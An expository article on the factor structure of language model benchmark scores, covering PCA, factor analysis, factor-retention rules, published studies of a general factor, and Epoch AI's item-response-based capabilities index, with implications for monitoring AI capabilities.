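# The low-dimensional factor structure of language model benchmark results and what it means for monitoring AI capabilities

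## Benchmark score tables, factor analysis and the monitoring question

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Current models can also write software, search the web and operate other programs. Developers and outside testers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks cover, for example, graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software projects. The score is usually a percentage. A score matrix is a table of these scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

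Such tables are large and mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, searched developers' release posts, technical reports and public leaderboards and found scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the cells were filled. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the sparsest rows and columns, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Scores can be missing even when a single operator runs every test on a leaderboard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks from one such leaderboard, and only 96 configurations had all twelve scores. Filling the gaps is expensive. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the evaluations users run to compare models for their own purposes can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

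The expense matters to anyone who monitors AI capabilities, whether at a government institute, a regulator or a laboratory's own safety team. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, ties its category of models with systemic risk to "high impact capabilities" and lists benchmarks as one way to assess them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics and have little interest in its score on any particular mathematics test. Monitors want to know the same about many other subjects but cannot test them all, so it matters whether testing a few domains would be enough.

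Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its analysis *benchmark correlations*. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics nearly as well as a second mathematics test does. Epoch AI warns that a sample of models from 2019 to 2025 will produce high correlations between almost any two tests, because the old models do badly on everything.

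### The factor model

Factor analysis turns this agreement between tests into a model with estimable parts. Kearns writes it for benchmarks as

x = Lf + e

The list x contains one model's scores on p benchmarks, and the shorter list f contains its values on k unobserved factors. L is a table of weights with p rows and k columns, and e contains the remainder for each benchmark. Analysts usually standardise the scores first, so that every benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model.

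A loading is an entry in L: the weight with which a factor enters a benchmark's score. With a single factor, benchmark j follows x_j = λ_j f + e_j, where λ_j is its loading. The model assumes that the factor has variance 1 and that the leftovers are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. Two things follow. The variance of each benchmark splits into two parts,

1 = λ_j² + ψ_j

and the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. The estimation runs in the other direction: the correlations are known, and the analyst looks for loadings whose products come as close to them as possible. If all or nearly all benchmarks load positively on the dimension that explains the largest share of the differences between models, that dimension is the general factor.

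The first part, λ_j², is the benchmark's shared variance. The second, ψ_j, is its specific variance, which the common factors do not explain. Specific variance describes a benchmark across all the models in the table. A residual is one model's actual score on one benchmark minus the score that the factors predict.

Specific variance combines measurement error with real ability in the benchmark's own domain, such as skill at chess problems that has little to do with anything else in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the random variation between repeated runs of the same test at 1 to 3 points, and a change in the testing software can shift a score by more than 5. *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model* shows, both in theory and in simulations, that ordinary factor analysis estimates only the sum of the two components. The method still estimates the loadings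 well, but a monitor cannot tell from a large ψ_j alone whether it reflects an unreliable test or a capability that the general factor does not track.

### Components and factors

Many studies of benchmark scores instead use principal component analysis (PCA), which has no e term. Each principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with squared weights that add up to 1. The first component has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance among the weighted sums uncorrelated with all earlier components. There are as many components as benchmarks. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. Since every standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues of a ten-benchmark table add up to 10.

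Applied researchers often confuse principal component analysis (PCA) with factor analysis, as van der Eijk and Rose (2015) observe of social science in *Risky Business*. Kearns describes PCA as a factor model with all the errors set to zero. PCA therefore tries to reproduce the variance caused by a quirk in one benchmark's answer format, just as it does the variance that the benchmarks share.

An example with round numbers makes the difference visible. Suppose ten benchmarks correlate with one another at exactly 0.7, close to Epoch AI's median. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is then

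1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3

and each of the nine others is 0.3. The first component weights all ten benchmarks equally, so it is in effect the average score, and it carries 7.3 of the 10 units of variance, or 73%.

A one-factor model fitted to the same table has equal loadings. The product of any two must be 0.7, so each is the square root of 0.7, about 0.84. The factor explains 70% of each benchmark's variance, and the other 30% is specific to that benchmark. The component explains 73% because it averages the benchmarks, including their specific parts. These parts largely cancel out over ten benchmarks but still add 0.3 units to the component's variance. The gap between the two percentages would be 7.5 points with four benchmarks and would nearly vanish with a hundred.

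The one-factor model also explains 100% of the common variance, because common variance is defined as the variance that the factors explain. "Variance explained" therefore has at least two possible denominators, and the figure for this one table can be 73%, 70% or 100%.

Real tables produce the same ambiguity. On the 96 complete rows of Zhu's matrix, the first principal component carries 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu also extracted three factors and reports that the first holds 74.5% of the common variance. The second percentage has a smaller base, so the two are not directly comparable. The first factor accounts for 7.79 of the 10.45 units of variance that the three factors explain together, which is about 65% of the table's twelve units. Some of the gap between 65% and 79.4% also comes from the fitting method, since PCA maximizes the variance on the first component and the maximum-likelihood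 method that Zhu used optimizes a different criterion. To interpret such a percentage, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of and how many factors the analyst extracted.

### How many factors to keep

The oldest common rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should explain more variance than a single benchmark does. Van der Eijk and Rose report that this is the most frequently used rule in social research and that methodologists reject it almost unanimously. One problem is that even unrelated variables correlate slightly by chance in a finite sample. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that this pushes some eigenvalues above 1 where no factor exists.

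Parallel analysis corrects for chance directly. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one and computes the eigenvalues of each. A factor is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random eigenvalues of the same rank, usually their average or 95th percentile. In Zhu's data the first eigenvalue is 9.53, compared with 1.79 for the random tables, and the second is 0.91, compared with 1.57, so both rules keep one factor.

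Parallel analysis can still keep too many factors. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of survey answers that each had one true dimension, and parallel analysis often found more than one, though less often than the Kaiser criterion did. They simulated five-category survey items, so their error rates don't apply to benchmark percentages. One cause of the errors was that variables skewed in opposite directions can form a spurious factor. This may also happen with benchmark scores, because a score matrix usually mixes easy benchmarks, where many models score near 100%, with hard ones, where many score near zero. To spread out the scores at both ends of the scale, Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert each percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)).

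The opposite mistake, missing a real factor, is more worrying for someone monitoring capabilities. With 96 models, parallel analysis would keep a second factor in Zhu's table only if its eigenvalue exceeded 1.5, which is one and a half benchmarks' worth of variance. A single benchmark uncorrelated with all the others would form a component with an eigenvalue of about 1, so parallel analysis would drop it, however important its subject.

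Another approach is to hide some of the known scores, fit one factor to the rest, predict the hidden scores and record the error, then repeat with two factors, three and so on. Using too few factors misses real structure, and using too many fits noise. The number of factors with the lowest error is the effective rank of the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find an effective rank of two, with the error rising beyond that. They use the median error, which suits their purpose of predicting roughly where a model will land but is insensitive to a few very large misses. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) states that its own prediction tests cannot cover cells that were empty from the start, because there is no true score to check against. The same limit applies here, so the method measures only how predictable the published scores are.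 Scores that nobody obtained, or that a developer kept private, could be more or less predictable.

The rules for choosing how many factors to keep can also disagree on the same table. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or tool-using work from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, even though parallel analysis had kept only one. Two, four or five factors also beat the average. The gain is modest, and it reverses when decision-tree methods replace the linear regressions, although the decision-tree methods fit worse overall. Zhu's explanation is that an extra factor can be too weak to stand out from random data and still improve predictions.

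Owen and Wang (2015) give the general theory behind this in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, which sorts factors by strength. Strong factors are almost always detected. Weaker ones still improve the estimate, even weaker ones are detectable but so badly estimated that including them makes the result worse, and the weakest can't be distinguished from noise by any method based on eigenvalues. The best number of factors for prediction can therefore be smaller than the true number. If two factors predict best in a dataset of 84 models, the models may differ in only two ways, or in twenty, of which eighteen are too weak to estimate from that many models. In the simplest version of the theory, the detection threshold falls as the number of observations per variable grows, which for a score matrix means more models per benchmark.

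### Two readings of what is left over

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found the same pattern in people. Scores on diverse mental tests correlated positively, and Spearman proposed one underlying variable, g, to explain this. In human test batteries, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single capacity that causes the correlations, and the regularity does not establish that such a capacity exists. For language models, too, a general factor might summarise several causes, such as size, release date and training data.

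Someone monitoring AI capabilities can use a summary of benchmark scores without knowing its cause, but they need to know what it leaves out. There are two competing views on what that is.

One interpretation is that models differ in only one or two important ways, and that the variation the main factors don't explain is mostly noise from prompt wording, luck and faulty questions. A parallel analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component and a borderline second. The others are about as small as random data would produce. If this interpretation is completely right, a few well-chosen tests are enough to monitor capabilities, and a surprising result on another test is a reason to check that test.

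On the second reading, what the main factor leaves unexplained includes the capabilities that a monitor most needs to see. Epoch AI concludes from the borderline component that scores reflect more than general capability and noise. Owen and Wang make a similar point about factor analysis in general. In a table of animal measurements, the strong factor is body size, which is already known, and the useful insights may lie in the weak factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who have the most to gain from predictability, warn that a benchmark can still be necessary when its score can be inferred, because running it can show where a model fails.

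The leftover 30% in the ten-benchmark table could be pure measurement error, in which case a second run of the same test would give a different leftover. It could also reflect ten separate skills, each measured perfectly, in which case the same leftover would appear on every run and on any new test of the same skill. The correlation matrix is identical in both cases, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

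## Factor analyses of published benchmark scores

Researchers have run factor analyses on tables of benchmark scores since 2023. Most find one large general factor, but the number of factors they keep ranges from one to eight.

### Studies from 2023 and 2024

The earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), covers models of the GPT-3 generation. It analyses the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of tests that Stanford researchers ran on many models under the same conditions. The average correlation between tasks is 0.56. Using the Hull method, which balances goodness of fit against the number of factors, the team settled on three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. "Language modelling" here means how accurately a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text. The factors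 explain 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively, or 82% in total, allowing for rounding.

However, the three factors reproduce the correlations between tasks poorly. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a factor model fits than one in which no two tasks correlate, was 0.70, and analysts usually want a value above 0.95. The related Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) was 0.61. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures the remaining misfit, was 0.26 and should be below about 0.06. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It sorted the tasks into nearly the same three groups, though it used the same 29 language models.

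Three of those models account for most of the variance on two of the factors. The paper lists every model's score on every factor, and squaring the scores gives each model's contribution to a factor's variance. Two of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, contribute about 78% of the variance on the reasoning factor. The smallest InstructGPT model is four standard deviations below the average on the language modelling factor and contributes about 55% of its variance. Without these three models, the factors might be quite different.

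A single general factor could still underlie the three factors. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlate at 0.22. A general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.43 on language modelling and 0.51 on reasoning would produce these correlations. However, three correlations are too few to test whether such a factor exists, and with 29 models the confidence interval around 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

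*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed two public leaderboards and reported a single factor that explained about 85% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reported a general factor that explained about 66%. Later papers sometimes confuse the two figures, which come from different data and different statistical models.

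For the 2024 paper, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were slight variants of one another, so they filtered the set. The strictest filter left 591 models, and looser filters that left 1,599 or 2,415 gave similar results. The 12 tests were meant to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. A factor model with these four abilities under a general factor failed because it produced impossible negative variances for two of them.

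Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly (TLI 0.81), and so did a two-factor model (0.87). A bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also depend on a second factor, fitted better. Ilić and Gignac also allowed three pairs of similar tests to share some of the variance that the factors didn't explain. The general factor explains 65.6% of the total variance in the 12 tests, and the second factor explains about a quarter of the variance in the tests that depend on it.

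Ilić and Gignac chose this model after trying several on the same data, so its good fit is weak evidence for this exact structure. Nine of the 12 tests are parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects, and the three composites of its knowledge questions correlate at 0.98 to 0.99. They acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

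Percentages are hard to compare across these studies because their methods, models and benchmarks all differ. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) applied one method to five leaderboards. One was the paper's own benchmark, which tested 83 models on eight Danish-language tasks, from citizenship-exam questions to news summaries. On that benchmark, the first factor accounted for 93% of the variance and the second for 7%. On the other four leaderboards, the first factor's share ranged from 77% to 97%.

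These figures seem higher than those in other studies partly because they are percentages of a different total. The two Danish factors add up to 100%, which can only happen if the percentages are shares of the variance the factors explain, excluding variance specific to each task. The first principal component of the same Danish table explains 75% of the total variance, which is much closer to the results of other studies.

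### Studies since 2025

The general factor still appears in recent data with harder benchmarks and newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks cover areas including graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and tool use. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explains 75% of the total variance. Loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The squared loadings show that the factor explains 59% of the variance between models on Humanity's Last Exam and 89% on GPQA Diamond.

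That 75% is close to the 79.4% that Zhu found for the first principal component on another leaderboard. Krakauer reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Such a high figure is unsurprising because the models range from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, and new models improved on all five benchmarks over that period.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight factors, the most of any analysis in this section. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, with three prompts per task, and had another language model grade the free-text answers. They gave the factors names such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised domain knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

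Maimon and colleagues tested how stable this solution was. Leaving out any one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees, and leaving out a random 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees. When they extracted only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. So the eight factors can be reproduced from this table, but some are weak. The strongest loading on the "social and ethical judgment" factor is 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it.

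Maimon and colleagues also compared the factors with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For the 13 models with ratings, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.28 for the average of the PCA scores, which they take as a point in favour of factor analysis over PCA. The plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86, so the eight factors add nothing to an ordinary average for predicting which models people like.

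Epoch AI used a more varied collection of benchmarks, including video questions, computer use and a factory-building game. Its PCA covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance, noticeably less than in the tables above. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics.

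The borderline second component gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised this pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so the component was named "Claudiness". The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so it could equally be named after the contrast between the two companies.

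Noise alone would be unlikely to sort models so neatly by developer, which is a reason to take the component seriously despite the borderline test. Epoch AI connects the component with Anthropic's focus on coding and agent tasks, and treats it as modest evidence that the general factor depends partly on what developers choose to train. Two models with the same overall score may have different strengths, and knowing who developed them helps somewhat in predicting those strengths. The models in the analysis date from 2024 and 2025, and a change in either company's priorities could weaken or reverse the pattern.

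Epoch AI has also published the correlations between benchmarks, without extracting factors. The median correlation is 0.73, for benchmarks chosen so that every pair has at least five models in common. The write-up's summary gives the number of benchmarks as 17, but its analysis notes give 15. The summary also gives median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, while the notes reverse the two. The summary's order must be correct, because Epoch AI describes the correlations across categories as nearly as high as those within them.

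The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 may understate how much the subject of a test matters. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so two unrelated tests in "other" count as a same-category pair. This probably lowers the median within categories. Some of the individual correlations are also very uncertain. If two tests had five models in common and their scores were unrelated, their rank correlation would still be 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

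The caveat about release dates matters more for some benchmarks than for others. METR, an independent evaluator, has time-horizon measurements that estimate how long a task a model can complete, and these span 2019 to 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with such a short window may well rank some models differently. A lower correlation for Fiction.liveBench would therefore not show that reading long stories is a more distinct skill than the one METR measures.

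The table below gives the base of each percentage where it is clear.

| Study | Models × benchmarks | How the number of factors was chosen | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Hull method | 3 | 82% of the total for all three |
| Ilić | two leaderboards | single factor reported | 1 | about 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | best-fitting of several models | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% of the total for the general factor |
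| Holm and colleagues | 83 × 8 | Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis | 1 | 93% of common variance; 75% of the total by PCA |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Kaiser criterion and an 85% threshold | 8 | threshold of 85% for all eight |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | parallel analysis | 1 | 75% of the total |
| Krakauer | 19 × 5 | Kaiser criterion | 1 | 90% of the total by PCA |
| Zhu | 96 × 12 | parallel analysis | 1 | 79.4% of the total by PCA |
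| Epoch AI | models with 8 or more scores, gaps filled | parallel analysis | 1, plus 1 borderline | about half of the total by PCA |

### Why the counts run from one to eight

Some of the spread in the number of factors comes from the rules for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues aimed for factors that together explained 85% of the variance. In the earlier example of ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, the first component explains 73% of the variance and each of the others explains 3%. An 85% threshold would therefore keep five components, even though the table was built with a single common factor. The Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis would each keep one.

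The results of parallel analysis also depend on the version used. The version described earlier uses the eigenvalues of the total variance, as in PCA, while another uses only shared variance. Random data have very little shared variance, so the second version sets a much lower threshold for keeping a factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares the rules on a table of eight safety benchmarks. The PCA version kept two factors, while the shared-variance version and the CFI both supported three. No solution fitted closely by the RMSEA.

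Parallel analysis can keep very small factors when the sample is large, because even a tiny factor can then be distinguished from chance. Holm and colleagues applied it to a leaderboard with 2,859 models and six benchmarks, and it kept a second factor that accounted for only 3% of the explained variance. Other studies that used parallel analysis also kept several factors. Kearns found five in raw leaderboard scores, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found up to three, although the first explained almost 70% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead chose the number of factors by prediction error and arrived at two.

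Two analysts who keep the same number of factors can still divide the variance among those factors differently, because each can rotate the factors after extracting them. Rotation changes the loadings but not the fit. Suppose all benchmarks load at 0.8 on a general factor. Half of them, the coding tests, also load at 0.4 on a second factor, and the other half, the mathematics tests, load at −0.4 on it. The general factor then explains 64% of the variance and the second explains 16%.

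Rotating both factors by 45 degrees gives the coding tests loadings of 0.85 on one new factor and 0.28 on the other, and the mathematics tests the reverse. Each factor now explains 40% of the variance. The table appears to show separate coding and mathematics abilities of equal importance and no general factor, even though the correlations between the tests have not changed. For this reason, Zhu warns about varimax, a common rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated. Maimon and colleagues also kept their factors uncorrelated, so their eight skills are compatible with a strong general factor in the same scores.

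The factors an analysis finds depend on the benchmarks it includes. Burnell's analysis found a language-modelling factor because HELM contains several direct tests of text prediction. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks that include no such tests, so this factor could not appear. Holm and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using two versions of the ScandEval leaderboard that each cover 199 models. On the eight Danish tasks alone, the first factor accounts for 88% of the common variance and the Kaiser criterion retains one factor. On the full set of 24 tasks, which covers several languages, the first factor's share falls to 77% and the criterion retains two factors.

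The factors also depend on which models are sampled. Burnell's sample combined models trained only to predict text with models also trained to follow instructions. Instruction training correlated with lower language modelling scores (−0.50) and higher reasoning scores (0.44), which helped separate the two factors. A sample of only instruction-trained models would lose most of this contrast.

To look for changes over time, Krakauer ran a separate PCA on the models from each period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but stresses that four models are too few to confirm it. The drop is very weak evidence of specialisation, because the first component would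 explain around 60% of the variance even if four models had random scores on four benchmarks.

Maimon and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that the structure shifts. They estimated the factors from 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The normalised squared error was 0.10 for the older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Some increase is normal for models not used in the estimation, but one this large also suggests that factors from last year's models don't reliably describe this year's. Maimon and colleagues nonetheless conclude that new models mostly move within the existing structure.

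Analysts must also decide how to handle missing scores. One option is to drop models and benchmarks until the table is complete, which cut Krakauer's from 39 models and 14 benchmarks to 19 models and five benchmarks. This favours popular models and well-known tests, and the first benchmarks dropped are niche ones, where a separate ability might show up. The other option is to estimate the missing scores. Epoch AI based each estimate on the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closest. If a Claude model lacks a score on an office-work test and its nearest neighbours are other Claude models, its estimate is based on their scores. The procedure could therefore have strengthened the Claudiness component, although it is unlikely to have created it.

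### Domains outside the table

All of these studies extract factors from correlations between benchmark scores, so their results don't cover domains that no benchmark tested. If a general factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, that figure doesn't apply to an eleventh benchmark on a new subject. Burnell and colleagues make this point about their own three factors and mention poetry and fiction as abilities that HELM did not test. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence because they had no spatial tasks.

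Identifying a factor that is unrelated to the rest of the table takes at least three tests from the same domain. With one test, the analysis cannot separate a domain ability from measurement error. With two, there is one correlation between them and two loadings to estimate, so many pairs of loadings fit equally well. Three tests give three correlations for three loadings. Most leaderboards have several tests each for mathematics and coding but one or none for many other subjects, so they are well suited to detecting a separate mathematics factor but poorly suited to detecting most others.

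A table of benchmark scores can miss differences between models. Besides their factor analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden rule and the model must pick the missing piece from eight options. Scores on these puzzles were almost uncorrelated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (r = 0.09). People solved 81% of the puzzles. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 49% and GPT-5 solved 28%, an order nobody could have predicted from the general factor.

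With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Unreliable scores could also have lowered the correlation, since several models did little better than guessing. However, among the six models with scores on both tests, the puzzle scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual patterns. Those six did not include Qwen3-VL or GLM-4.6V, two of the three best puzzle solvers, so this correlation is little evidence about the models that upset the ranking. Qwen3-VL may be better at visual reasoning, or its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles, which have been public since 2019. Testing the models on new puzzles written after they were trained would help distinguish these explanations.

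## Latent-trait models of scores and individual test questions

Factor analysis treats a benchmark score as a straight-line function of ability, although no score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. It also needs a nearly complete table of models' scores, which few benchmark collections have. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, deals with both problems. Exam boards use it to compare students who took different exams.

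IRT describes the chance of a correct answer as an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's slope, or discrimination. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and 88% for someone two units above. With a slope of 2, someone one unit above already has an 88% chance. A question with a slope of zero gives everyone the same chance, so the answers provide no information about ability.

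The formula implies that the log-odds of success, log(P/(1 − P)), equal aθ − ab. This is a one-factor model in which the slope a is the loading. Missing answers cause little trouble, because each answer enters the calculation separately and a question that a test-taker never saw adds nothing.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this curve to whole benchmarks:

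score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about 19% of the full table. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's regularly updated version, now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

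The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, C's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore four units harder, and B is four units more capable than A.

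The scores determine only relative positions. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points on the ECI scale, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 means only that a model is halfway between those two.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty sharply, but it barely distinguishes among models far above that level, which all score near 100%, or among those far below it, which all score near zero. For the same reason, the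 ECI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The current version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives a 90% interval for every model except the two anchors.

Newly released hard benchmarks are difficult to place on the scale because most models score near zero on them at first. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

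The formula assumes a single capability, so the evidence for a general factor is how well the formula fits the scores, not the existence of an ECI. The R² between predicted and actual scores averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the formula was fitted to the same scores. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. But both measures rise with release date, which accounts for some of the agreement.

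### Gaps between predicted and actual scores

The fitted curve predicts each model's score on each benchmark, and the residuals are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. The Claude models' profile matches the "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's principal component analysis of almost the same data.

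A gap on one benchmark can have other causes. Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran different models with different software, and developers sometimes train for a particular test. Gaps on several benchmarks from the same domain are more convincing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes of the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one domain, such as mathematics. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155, those five points would raise the expected score from 50% to 60% if the slope were 0.08, and to 74% if it were 0.21.

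The domain indices can show that one model, or one company's models, stands out from the rest, but not that the whole field is moving faster in one domain, because Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Even if all developers' models improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else, the mathematics ECI would still have the same long-run trend as the general index.

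The general index also doesn't measure ability in subjects outside its benchmarks. It includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 and refit the whole model to publish a cyber index. The general index can be misleading even within the subjects it covers if a model has an unusual profile. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

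### Four axes and human test-takers

Humans do not fit on a single ability scale with language models. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly but score near chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, while many language models do the opposite. In a one-ability model, expected scores on every benchmark rise with ability, so a test-taker with a higher expected score than another on one benchmark must have a higher expected score on all of them. Such a model therefore cannot give a person a higher expected score than a language model on ARC-AGI and a lower one on GPQA Diamond.

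A Bayesian extension of the ECI from September 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. It also adds nine human tiers to the table, from average people to committees of experts. The expected score becomes

c_b + (1 − c_b) σ(λ_b1 θ_m1 + λ_b2 θ_m2 + λ_b3 θ_m3 + λ_b4 θ_m4 − d_b)

where c_b is the score from pure guessing, d_b is the difficulty and the four λs are the benchmark's loadings, all positive. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

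The developers chose each axis's name to describe the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively. "Fluid Intelligence" covers abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-2. "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning" covers GPQA, FrontierMath and questions about hazardous chemistry and biology. "Agentic Capabilities" covers long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, and "Legacy QA" covers older question-answering tests.

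In most runs of the analysis, the best models score higher than every human tier on the scientific axis. On the fluid axis, they score higher than average people but lower than domain experts. The scientific result is partly because the tests reward recall across a whole field. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scores 95% and domain experts score 81%. Skilled generalists score 22%, slightly below chance.

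Four axes predict left-out scores much better than one. The gain is about 1,000 ± 33 on the cross-validation measure, roughly nine times the gain from adding prior assumptions to the four-axis model (107 ± 18). Some of the improvement must come from including the human tiers, which a single axis could never fit, so the result does not mean that language models themselves differ in four important ways. The four abilities can also rise and fall together across models, so the result is compatible with a strong general factor.

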